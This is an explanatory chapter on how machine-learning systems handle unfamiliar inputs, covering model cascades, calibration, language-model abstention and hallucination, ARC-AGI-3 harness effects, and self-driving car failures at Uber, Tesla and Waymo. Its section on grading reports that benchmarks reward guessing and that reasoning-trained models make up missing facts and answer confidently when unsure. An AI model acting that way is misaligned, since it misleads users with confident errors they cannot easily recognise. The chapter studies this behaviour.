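If the small model uses 1 unit of computation per input and the large model uses 10, escalating 20% of inputs gives a mean of 3 units, and escalating 60% gives 7. The cascade saves computation as long as it escalates fewer than 90% of inputs. But each escalated input uses 11 units, more than if it had gone straight to the large model. If the models run one after the other and running time is proportional to computation, mean latency falls while tail latency rises. Even if only 2% of inputs need the large model, the 99th percentile latency is 11, so a system with a hard deadline of 10 would do better with the large model alone.

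### Two ways a cascade can fail under shift

An unfamiliar kind of input may lower the small model's confidence, so that many more inputs are passed to the larger model. The answers may remain good, but the system slows down. Suppose 100 inputs arrive each second at a server that can do 400 units of work per second. If each input takes 3 units on average, the server has capacity to spare. If fog raises the average to 7, it can complete only about 57 inputs a second. After a minute, about 2,600 are waiting, and a new input has to wait about 45 seconds, however easy it is. Attackers can also cause such a slowdown by crafting inputs that trigger the larger model.

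The small model may instead stay confident when it is wrong. Suppose it normally answers 80% of inputs itself and gets 2% of those wrong. In fog it still answers 75%, but gets 30% of those wrong. Mean compute per input rises only from 3 to 3.5, while the small model's uncaught errors rise from 1.6% to 22.5% of all inputs. The large model might have avoided many of these errors, but it never receives those images.

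A developer can detect a surge without labels by tracking the share of escalated inputs. In the second case that share hardly changes, so the developer needs labelled examples or a separate detector. This failure is realistic because a shift tends to lower accuracy more than confidence. A small model may also lose far more accuracy than a large one, as the smaller of two CLIP models did on LAION-C. Escalation helps most on such inputs, but only if the small model's confidence falls enough to trigger it.

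### Cascades with an error guarantee

The threshold determines how much accuracy a cascade gives up for speed. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to choose the threshold so that the cascade makes at most a set number of extra errors.

Early exits can change the error rate only through inputs that exit early and on which the early classifier and the full network disagree. Suppose 6,000 of 10,000 held-out images exit early, and the two disagree on 600 of these. The early classifier is wrong on 450 of the 600 and the full network on 300, including 150 on which both are wrong. Using the early answers then adds 150 errors, raising the error rate by 1.5 percentage points.

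That estimate could be too low by chance, so Park and colleagues calculate a statistical upper limit on the extra error. They then choose the lowest threshold that keeps this limit within the allowance. A lower threshold lets more images exit early, so this choice gives the fastest two-stage cascade that meets the requirement.

The experiment used a ResNet-101 with one early exit a quarter of the way through, with 20,000 ImageNet images to choose the threshold and 10,000 to test it. The rule allowed at most two percentage points of extra error, with 99.9% confidence. For comparison, one cascade used a simple confidence threshold of about 0.76, and another used estimated averages without a safety margin.

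| Method | Error (%) | Operations (billions) | Time on a graphics processor (% of full network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 22.32 | 7.83 | 100 |
| Simple confidence threshold | 22.34 | 6.60 | 60 |
| Averages without a margin | 24.54 | 4.62 | 40 |
| Threshold with guarantee | 23.26 | 5.33 | 45 |

The guaranteed cascade used 32% fewer operations and 55% less time, and added 0.94 points of error. The version without a margin was faster but exceeded the two-point error allowance. Park and colleagues write that the simple threshold did not improve speed, but in their own measurements it cut time by 40% with almost no extra error. The main advantage of their method is therefore the guarantee, though it also gives some extra speed when a developer can accept more errors.

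The guarantee covers the average over all inputs. The early exit could therefore meet it while failing on every member of a group that makes up 2% of inputs, even if the full network classifies them all correctly. The guarantee also does not limit the time taken by any one input. Most importantly, as Park and colleagues state, it holds only if new inputs come from the same distribution as the images used to choose the threshold. They suggest adding a detector for distribution shift or giving more weight to calibration images that resemble the new data.

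### Deciding what to send to the cloud

A phone or sensor can run a small model and send difficult inputs to a large model in a data centre. Huang uses conformal alignment to decide which inputs to keep on the device, aiming for answers as reliable as the large model's would be.

Conformal alignment starts with held-out inputs on which the developer has run both models, and with a score that predicts whether the small model's answer will agree with the large one's. If $m$ of the $n$ held-out inputs were cases of disagreement with a score at least as high as that of a new input, the new input gets the value

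$$p=\frac{1+m}{n+1}.$$

With 999 held-out inputs and nine such cases, $p$ is 0.01. A small $p$ is evidence that the models will agree, so the system answers the inputs with the smallest values on the device and sends the others to the cloud. A standard correction for testing many inputs at once sets the cut-off, which keeps the expected share of disagreements among the on-device answers below a chosen limit, such as 10%.

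This limit applies only to the answers the small model gives, while Park and colleagues limit extra errors across all inputs. The difference matters when few inputs stay on the device. If only a tenth of inputs exit early, allowing extra errors on 2% of all inputs would permit them on a fifth of those that exit early.

According to Huang, this cascade is the most efficient and reliable of the thesis's methods, and it sends only a fraction of inputs to the large model. But the guarantee again requires new inputs to resemble the held-out ones. If fog makes the small model disagree with the large one more often without lowering the score, too many of the small model's answers will stay on the device. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the large model. Both models may give an object from a new class the same wrong label, and the system will count that as agreement.

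## Language models on unanswerable and unfamiliar questions

An ImageNet classifier has a fixed training set and 1,000 known classes, so people can usually tell when a photograph shows something new. A large language model learns from much of the public web, and its developers seldom publish the full training data, so outsiders usually cannot check whether it contained a given question. It is also unclear what would count as a match, because almost every long prompt is a new sequence of words, but most prompts ask for something that resembles many passages in the training text.

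A wrong answer does not show that a question was out-of-distribution (OOD). In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 each time, although there is only one. The question is odd, but DeepSeek-R1, a related model that spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably. Kalai and colleagues therefore think unfamiliarity was probably not the main cause. Language models receive text in chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count without spelling the word out.

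Researchers test language models on inputs that should be difficult whatever the training text contained. These include questions with no answer, questions that leave out necessary information, questions about facts too rare to learn, and new kinds of task.

### Questions that call for abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. It groups the unanswerable questions into six kinds. The question about the dog below is from the paper, and the others are illustrations.

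| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | What did Homer look like? |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Stale (the answer may have changed since training) | Who is the prime minister? |
| Subjective | Which novel is the best? |
| Missing facts | How much of a drug, at 5 mg per kg, should my dog get? |
| Unclear intent | How far away is Cambridge? |

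Some of the missing-fact questions come from well-known maths and science tests. The team deleted everything before the final question, so a problem might be to work out how many apples are left without any numbers. A response counted as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, pointed out the problem or said "I don't know". A small language model classified the responses and was right on 88% of those that people had also labelled. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

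No model did best on every dataset. Recall was almost perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers and close to zero on a set of medical questions with missing facts. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference on average. A cascade that passes doubtful questions to a larger model may therefore gain little when the question has no answer.

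Kirichenko and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They compared two of these with the ordinary models they were built from, so each pair shared the same design and original training data. Reasoning training raised accuracy on answerable questions but reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in maths and science, which such training emphasises. The models often made up the missing facts.

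Two pairs of models are a small sample, and they date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may do better. A third family, Tülu 3, adds some evidence about the cause because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. Training on example answers and human preferences mostly increased abstention, though not on questions with missing facts. A final stage that rewarded answers that an automatic check marked as correct then reduced abstention.

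The models' reasoning often included expressions of doubt, even when the final answer was definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. These findings suggest that the failure is partly one of not acting on doubt, which may be easier to correct than missing knowledge. When given a written instruction describing when to abstain, models in AbstentionBench abstained more often without refusing many more answerable questions. The instruction adds little computation, although Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying problem.

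### Facts too rare to learn

Some questions have a definite answer that the model had little chance to learn. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew the date, and got three different wrong dates. Researchers call such plausible false statements hallucinations.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. To estimate how many it will lack, Kalai and colleagues use a method from Alan Turing. If 20 of the first 100 birds seen in a wood are the only ones of their species so far, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, facts that appear only once in the training text indicate how many others don't appear at all. Let $\text{sr}$ be the number of questions that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by the number $N$ of training examples. For arbitrary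 facts, with at least 99% probability, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{err}\ \ge\ \text{sr}-\frac{2}{E}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta.$$

Here $E$ is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration. If 20% of the examples are such one-off facts and $\delta$ is zero, the error rate is at least 18% with 100 million examples. With 10,000 examples, the bound is negative, so it gives no guarantee about the error rate.

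The result applies to base models, which have learned to imitate text but have had no further training. A base model that gives equal probability to all 365 dates is well calibrated about an unknown birthday, but when it names a date, it is wrong 364 times in 365. A system that abstains on every question it cannot look up makes no such errors, but its $\delta$ is large. Hallucination is therefore not inevitable, and Kalai and colleagues offer a separate explanation for why it persists after later training.

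### Grading that rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore earns $p$ points on average, so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining.

If a wrong answer instead costs one point, guessing earns

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1,$$

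which is positive only when $p$ exceeds 50%. At 10% confidence, a guess now loses 0.8 points on average. More generally, a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ points makes guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of $t$. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of three points, and one of 90% requires nine.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. On the other 40, the first model abstains and the second guesses, getting four right and 36 wrong. Under ordinary grading, which only counts correct answers, the second model scores 64 and the first scores 60. If each wrong answer also subtracts one point, the second model's score falls to 28 and the first model's stays at 60.

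Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests would not help much while most tests reward guessing. They propose adding penalties for wrong answers to existing tests and stating the confidence threshold in each question, so that models can adjust to it.

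The arithmetic is certain, but it does not show how much hallucination results from grading. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading rules. The Tülu 3 results fit their explanation, since abstention fell after a stage that rewarded only correct answers. But that stage may have contained few unanswerable problems, which could have reduced abstention under any grading rule. A penalty for wrong answers also works only if the model can estimate its chance of being right.

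### Ways to estimate uncertainty

A language model computes a probability for each token, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer with almost no extra computation. However, this is the probability of one particular wording. If a model gives 80% of its probability to the right answer, spread evenly over four ways of phrasing it, each phrasing gets only 20%. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterwards.

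A user can ask the model to state its confidence, which adds only a few tokens. The model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its text, so the number may be only weakly related to accuracy unless training has connected the two.

Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, compares several answers to the same question:

1. The system samples several answers, with some randomness in the choice of words.
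2. Another model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
3. The system computes the entropy of the groups, which is high when the answers are spread over many meanings.

In its simplest form, if a share $s_g$ of the answers falls in group $g$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_g s_g\ln s_g.$$

Suppose ten answers about the capital of Australia are all worded differently, but seven mean Canberra and three mean Sydney. The entropy over wordings is 2.30, the highest possible for ten answers, while the entropy over meanings is 0.61. If all ten meant Canberra, the entropy over meanings would be zero.

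This method would have exposed the three different birthdays. It would miss a mistake that the model repeats every time, such as a common misconception from its training text. Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and comparing them adds more. A reasoning model that writes 5,000 tokens per answer would write 50,000. A system can generate the answers in parallel, as with the members of an ensemble, so latency may rise much less than computation.

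### Confidence before and after reasoning

Stated confidence would need the least computation of these methods if training could make it accurate. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence once before reasoning and again after answering. The two numbers estimate different things. Before reasoning, a model can estimate only how often it solves similar problems, whereas after answering it can also use its working.

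During training, the model attempts each problem several times and states two confidence numbers on each attempt. If six of eight attempts succeed, the target for the first number is 0.75 on every attempt. The target for the second is 1 on the six successful attempts and 0 on the other two. The model receives a reward of $1-(p-t)^2$ for each number, where $p$ is the stated confidence and $t$ is the target, in addition to rewards for a correct answer and the right format.

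Finlay and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters on maths problems, and tested them on similar problems and on three other sets: GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA (short factual questions that both models almost always got wrong). These three sets are OOD relative to the maths training, but not necessarily relative to the web text the models first learned from. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of the confidence the models stated after answering. The middle column shows the best of four methods in which the model states its confidence only once.

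| Test and model | Reward for correct answers only | Best single estimate | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 7B | 0.211 | 0.059 | 0.028 |
| Maths, 30B | 0.162 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| GPQA, 7B | 0.609 | 0.127 | 0.093 |
| GPQA, 30B | 0.400 | 0.090 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA, 7B | 0.317 | 0.121 | 0.082 |
| TriviaQA, 30B | 0.418 | 0.119 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA, 7B | 0.789 | 0.464 | 0.296 |
| SimpleQA, 30B | 0.942 | 0.374 | 0.399 |

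CALIBER had the lowest error in every row except the last. On maths, it was 0.9 and 1.6 percentage points less accurate than models rewarded only for correct answers. The maths results may be slightly optimistic, because the team used the same test problems to choose which version of each model to report. The rival methods were simplified versions of published ones, which made the comparison more even but may understate what the originals can do.

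CALIBER's confidence was least accurate on SimpleQA, the test with the most wrong answers. The 30B model was right only 4.9% of the time, so CALIBER's calibration error of 0.399 implies an average stated confidence of about 45%. A rival method had a lower calibration error but was worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.599, compared with CALIBER's 0.673). Neither method did well. Stating 5% confidence in every answer would give a calibration error near zero and a Brier score of about 0.05, compared with CALIBER's 0.214, though it would not separate right answers from wrong ones.

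The results also give some support to the argument about grading. Rewarding only correct answers reduced the 7B model's AUROC on maths from 0.644 to 0.502, so its stated confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Adding a reward for accurate confidence raised the AUROC to 0.806. Finlay and colleagues did not test whether the models would abstain when their confidence was low.

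Reasoning changed the stated confidence only a little. On the three unfamiliar sets, the 7B model's confidence rose by an average of 5 percentage points when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 when it was wrong.

### When longer reasoning helps

Longer reasoning often improves accuracy on hard problems with definite answers. The model in *s1* (2025) solved 57% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition when it used an average of 7,320 tokens of reasoning, but the paper found that such gains eventually level off. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar puzzles, reports a similar pattern in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Models can also use more computation by generating many answers. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes work in which performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. If going from one attempt to ten adds eight percentage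 points, going from ten to 100 would add about another eight.

This computation can substitute for a larger model. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), smaller models sometimes beat much larger ones when both have a similar computing budget per answer. Longer reasoning has also generally made models more robust to adversarial inputs.

These gains do not extend to abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues stopped one reasoning model at limits ranging from 512 to 4,096 tokens and made it answer. Its accuracy rose with more tokens, but abstention stayed level on one set of maths problems and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

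Whether such a trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common unanswerable questions are. Suppose longer reasoning raises accuracy on answerable questions from 70% to 80% and lowers abstention on unanswerable ones from 60% to 40%. If one question in ten is unanswerable, the overall error rate falls from 31% to 24%. With these figures, longer reasoning increases total errors only if more than a third of questions are unanswerable. But the errors it adds are definite answers to unanswerable questions, which users may find hard to recognise as errors.

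Longer reasoning can also make answers to easy questions worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave nine reasoning models questions such as how many fruits someone has, given an apple and an orange, with irrelevant probabilities or computer code inserted before the question. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% without reasoning to between 85 and 90% with long reasoning when the insertion was probabilities, and to about 80% when it was code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 changed less with the probabilities as it reasoned longer, and improved with the code.

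DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell the most, from 70% to 30% on questions with five distractions. However, this drop appeared only when Gema and colleagues let the model choose how long to reason and compared its shorter and longer attempts at the same question. An attempt may be long because the model has already made a mistake, so this comparison does not show that length caused the errors. The results for Claude Opus 4 are stronger evidence, because its accuracy also fell when the researchers set its reasoning budget.

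In another test, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of students with their grades largely corrected this. On standard arithmetic tests, the models stayed accurate with longer reasoning. Gema and colleagues tested models from 2025 on tasks designed to find failures, so the results show that longer reasoning can do harm but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

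### Games without instructions

Some new tests measure whether a system can learn tasks it was not trained on. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes ARC Prize's set of interactive games, which have no instructions or stated goal, so players must discover the rules by trying actions. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people solved all 135 games without preparation.

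The score measures efficiency as well as success. For each completed level it is

$$\min\left\{1,\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right\},$$

where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A system that needs 100 actions where the person needed ten scores 1% for that level. A low total can therefore mean that a system solved few levels or that it solved them slowly. Reasoning between actions does not count.

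When ARC Prize released the ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026, the best score it reported was 0.37%, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. All these scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. They show that language models can handle at least some tasks of this kind.

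It is less clear how unfamiliar the games still were. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that it used the test games themselves. The Decoder also reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. One private benchmark is limited evidence, but the pattern resembles the one for image distortions, where training on a distortion greatly raised accuracy on it.

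The harness also has a large effect on scores. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. ARC Prize's Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and shortens long histories to keep them usable. Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was turned off, 34 points more than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

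Across the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as quickly, probably because it did not have to work out the same things again. In this case, keeping earlier work improved both speed and success, and raised the score more than extra reasoning did.

A harness can also hide a lack of general ability. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had built a special harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet therefore rejects harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but accepts general settings available to every customer if the developer reports them and their cost.

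## Road vehicles: warnings that must come before a deadline

A car at 45 mph travels 20 metres in every second its software takes to decide, so a warning is useful only if it leaves the car or its driver enough time to act. A language model playing a puzzle game, by contrast, can reason between moves for any length of time without losing points.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the software's decisions from the car's records.

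The car carried radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
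| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its label, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions and treated the object as new. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that they would stay where they were. It therefore repeatedly treated a person walking steadily towards the car's lane as stationary or as travelling along the next lane. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her to the right, the direction in which she was walking.

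Keeping the earlier positions would probably have helped, whatever the label was. Someone crossing the road at 1.4 metres per second covers about four metres in three seconds, roughly the width of a lane on that road.

The right label might not have been enough, because the software did not treat crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it consistently labelled them as a pedestrian. These crossings were normal for the road. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company's operators told investigators that they had encountered people crossing this way.

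### A one-second wait to avoid false alarms

When the software detected an emergency, it began "action suppression", holding back from braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the delay began.

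After that second had passed, the software braked up to its limits only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the collision less severe. This left the software little chance to act, because if avoiding a stationary obstacle already requires braking beyond the limit, it will require even harder braking a second later.

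A simple calculation shows how much time the software had. A car that travels at speed $v$ and brakes at a steady rate $a$ stops within

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The car was moving at 44.6 mph (19.9 metres per second) 2.6 seconds before impact. It had about 52 metres left and needed 28 to stop if it braked at 7 m/s². When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had slowed to 43.2 mph, had about 23 metres left and needed 27. The true distances left were one or two metres shorter because the car was already slowing slightly for a planned turn. Dividing the stopping distance by the speed gives $v/2a$, the minimum time before impact at which braking must start to prevent the collision. Here it was 1.4 seconds, so the software recognised the emergency about 0.2 seconds too late.

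This calculation assumes that the brakes reach full force at once. At Uber's limit of 5 m/s³, deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and the stopping distance from 44.6 mph grows to about 42 metres. The car could still have stopped if it had started braking 2.6 seconds before impact, but the latest time to start braking moves from 1.4 seconds before impact to about 2.1.

The limit also made the one-second delay matter less. The car hit the woman at about 39 mph. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit her at about 34 mph with the limit, or about 16 mph if the brakes had reached 7 m/s² instantly. Removing the delay while keeping the limit would therefore have reduced the impact speed by only about 5 mph. The software lost most of its time earlier, when it failed to predict her path.

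### The operator and the Volvo's own brakes

Uber relied on the operator in emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

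The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency, all of which it traced to a weak safety culture. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

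The system needed more than a more careful operator. The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation and miss more failures when failures are rare. Improving the software can therefore make its human backup less reliable. Five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber's software switched it off whenever the software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the woman's movement. Its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. It avoided the collision in 17 cases, because slowing the car gave her time to get out of the way, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph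 in the other three.

The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but independent evidence supports it. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with several changes:

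- The software keeps an object's earlier positions when its label changes and allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
- It no longer delays emergency braking, and it brakes even if it can only reduce the force of a collision.
- The limit on how fast braking increases rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's emergency braking stays on.
- Each car carries two operators, and a camera checks that the one in the driver's seat is watching the road.

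In Uber's simulation, the new software recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so its report is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph on busier roads.

### Tesla's warnings about poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a customer product rather than an experiment, also relies on a person to take over. In 2021, Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone. It also added a software monitor for unusual inputs, designed to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades the camera's view and to warn the driver.

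The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating whether the monitor works. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect conditions that impaired its view or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla found that an update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

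A driver needs a longer warning than an automatic brake does, because reacting takes time. If the driver's reaction time is $\tau$, the alert must come at least

$$T=\tau+\frac{v}{2a}$$

before the car would reach a stationary obstacle. At 65 mph, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², that is about 3.6 seconds, or 104 metres. A driver who has stopped paying attention may need longer. An alert one second before impact could count as a successful detection in a benchmark, but it would not give this driver time to touch the brake.

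In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation from a preliminary evaluation, which had covered about 2.4 million cars, to an engineering analysis. It has not found that the cars have a defect, and its July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), still refers to an "alleged defect". In the letter, NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise reduced visibility, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it hands over control. NHTSA also asks how far Tesla's cars have driven in each mode. Without that mileage, nine crashes cannot show how often the monitor fails, and NHTSA adds that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

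### Waymo and hazards that the car recognised

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to warn, so their software must also choose a safe response. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be impassable and "proceeded at reduced speed". WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that floodwater from a creek swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later.

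Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. The car had detected the hazard, so a better detector alone would not have solved the problem. Slowing down is sensible for a shallow puddle, but it does not make deep water safe to enter. Waymo first tightened its restrictions on driving in bad weather and updated its maps. The full remedy was still under development when NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall.

An earlier recall involved a similar fault. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation that the software is designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car waited, the software could classify it as blocking the bus and move it, overriding the rule to stay stopped for children's safety.

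Waymo updated the software by 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for completing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

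Waymo's cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed because they failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo had paused freeway rides in May and later resumed them. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

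California then barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles at the end of the month because they entered closed lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

### A good average with repeated failures

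These failures do not show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo claims that its cars have 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with any injury (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). Independent analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the cars' crash rate per mile was falling.

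A low crash rate can hide rare failures, just as a classifier's average accuracy can hide errors on a small subgroup. By early December 2025, school officials in Austin and Atlanta knew of 26 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so there was fewer than one known case per million miles over the roughly 15 weeks since term began. None of the cases caused an injury, so they did not affect the injury rate, but each put children at risk.

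The record is also less informative about deaths. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* reports that Waymo's comparison of pedestrian crashes covered 170 million miles. In the US, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have only about two fatal crashes over that distance on average, too few for a reliable comparison.

### A fast monitor with the power to act

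One solution is to add a simple monitor that can override the main software and trigger a fallback. Volvo's emergency braking could have served as this monitor in Tempe. The monitor has to detect that something is in the car's path and compare the time left with the time needed to stop. Because it does not have to plan a route or predict what everyone on the road will do, its program can be simpler, which makes it easier to test and its maximum running time easier to establish.

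The monitor should not fail for the same reasons as the main system. If the main system misses one pedestrian in 10,000, the monitor misses one in 100, and their failures are independent, one pedestrian in a million goes undetected. But if half of the main system's misses come from glare in a camera the monitor also uses, and the monitor misses all of those too, about 50 in a million go undetected. Detection scores computed from a classifier's own outputs have this weakness because they can use only the features the classifier has kept.

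A separate sensor reduces the overlap, but it may add its own false alarms. It also needs careful integration, as the conflict between the Volvo and Uber radars showed. Uber eventually solved that problem by changing the frequency of its radars and deciding which system's braking commands took priority in which circumstances.

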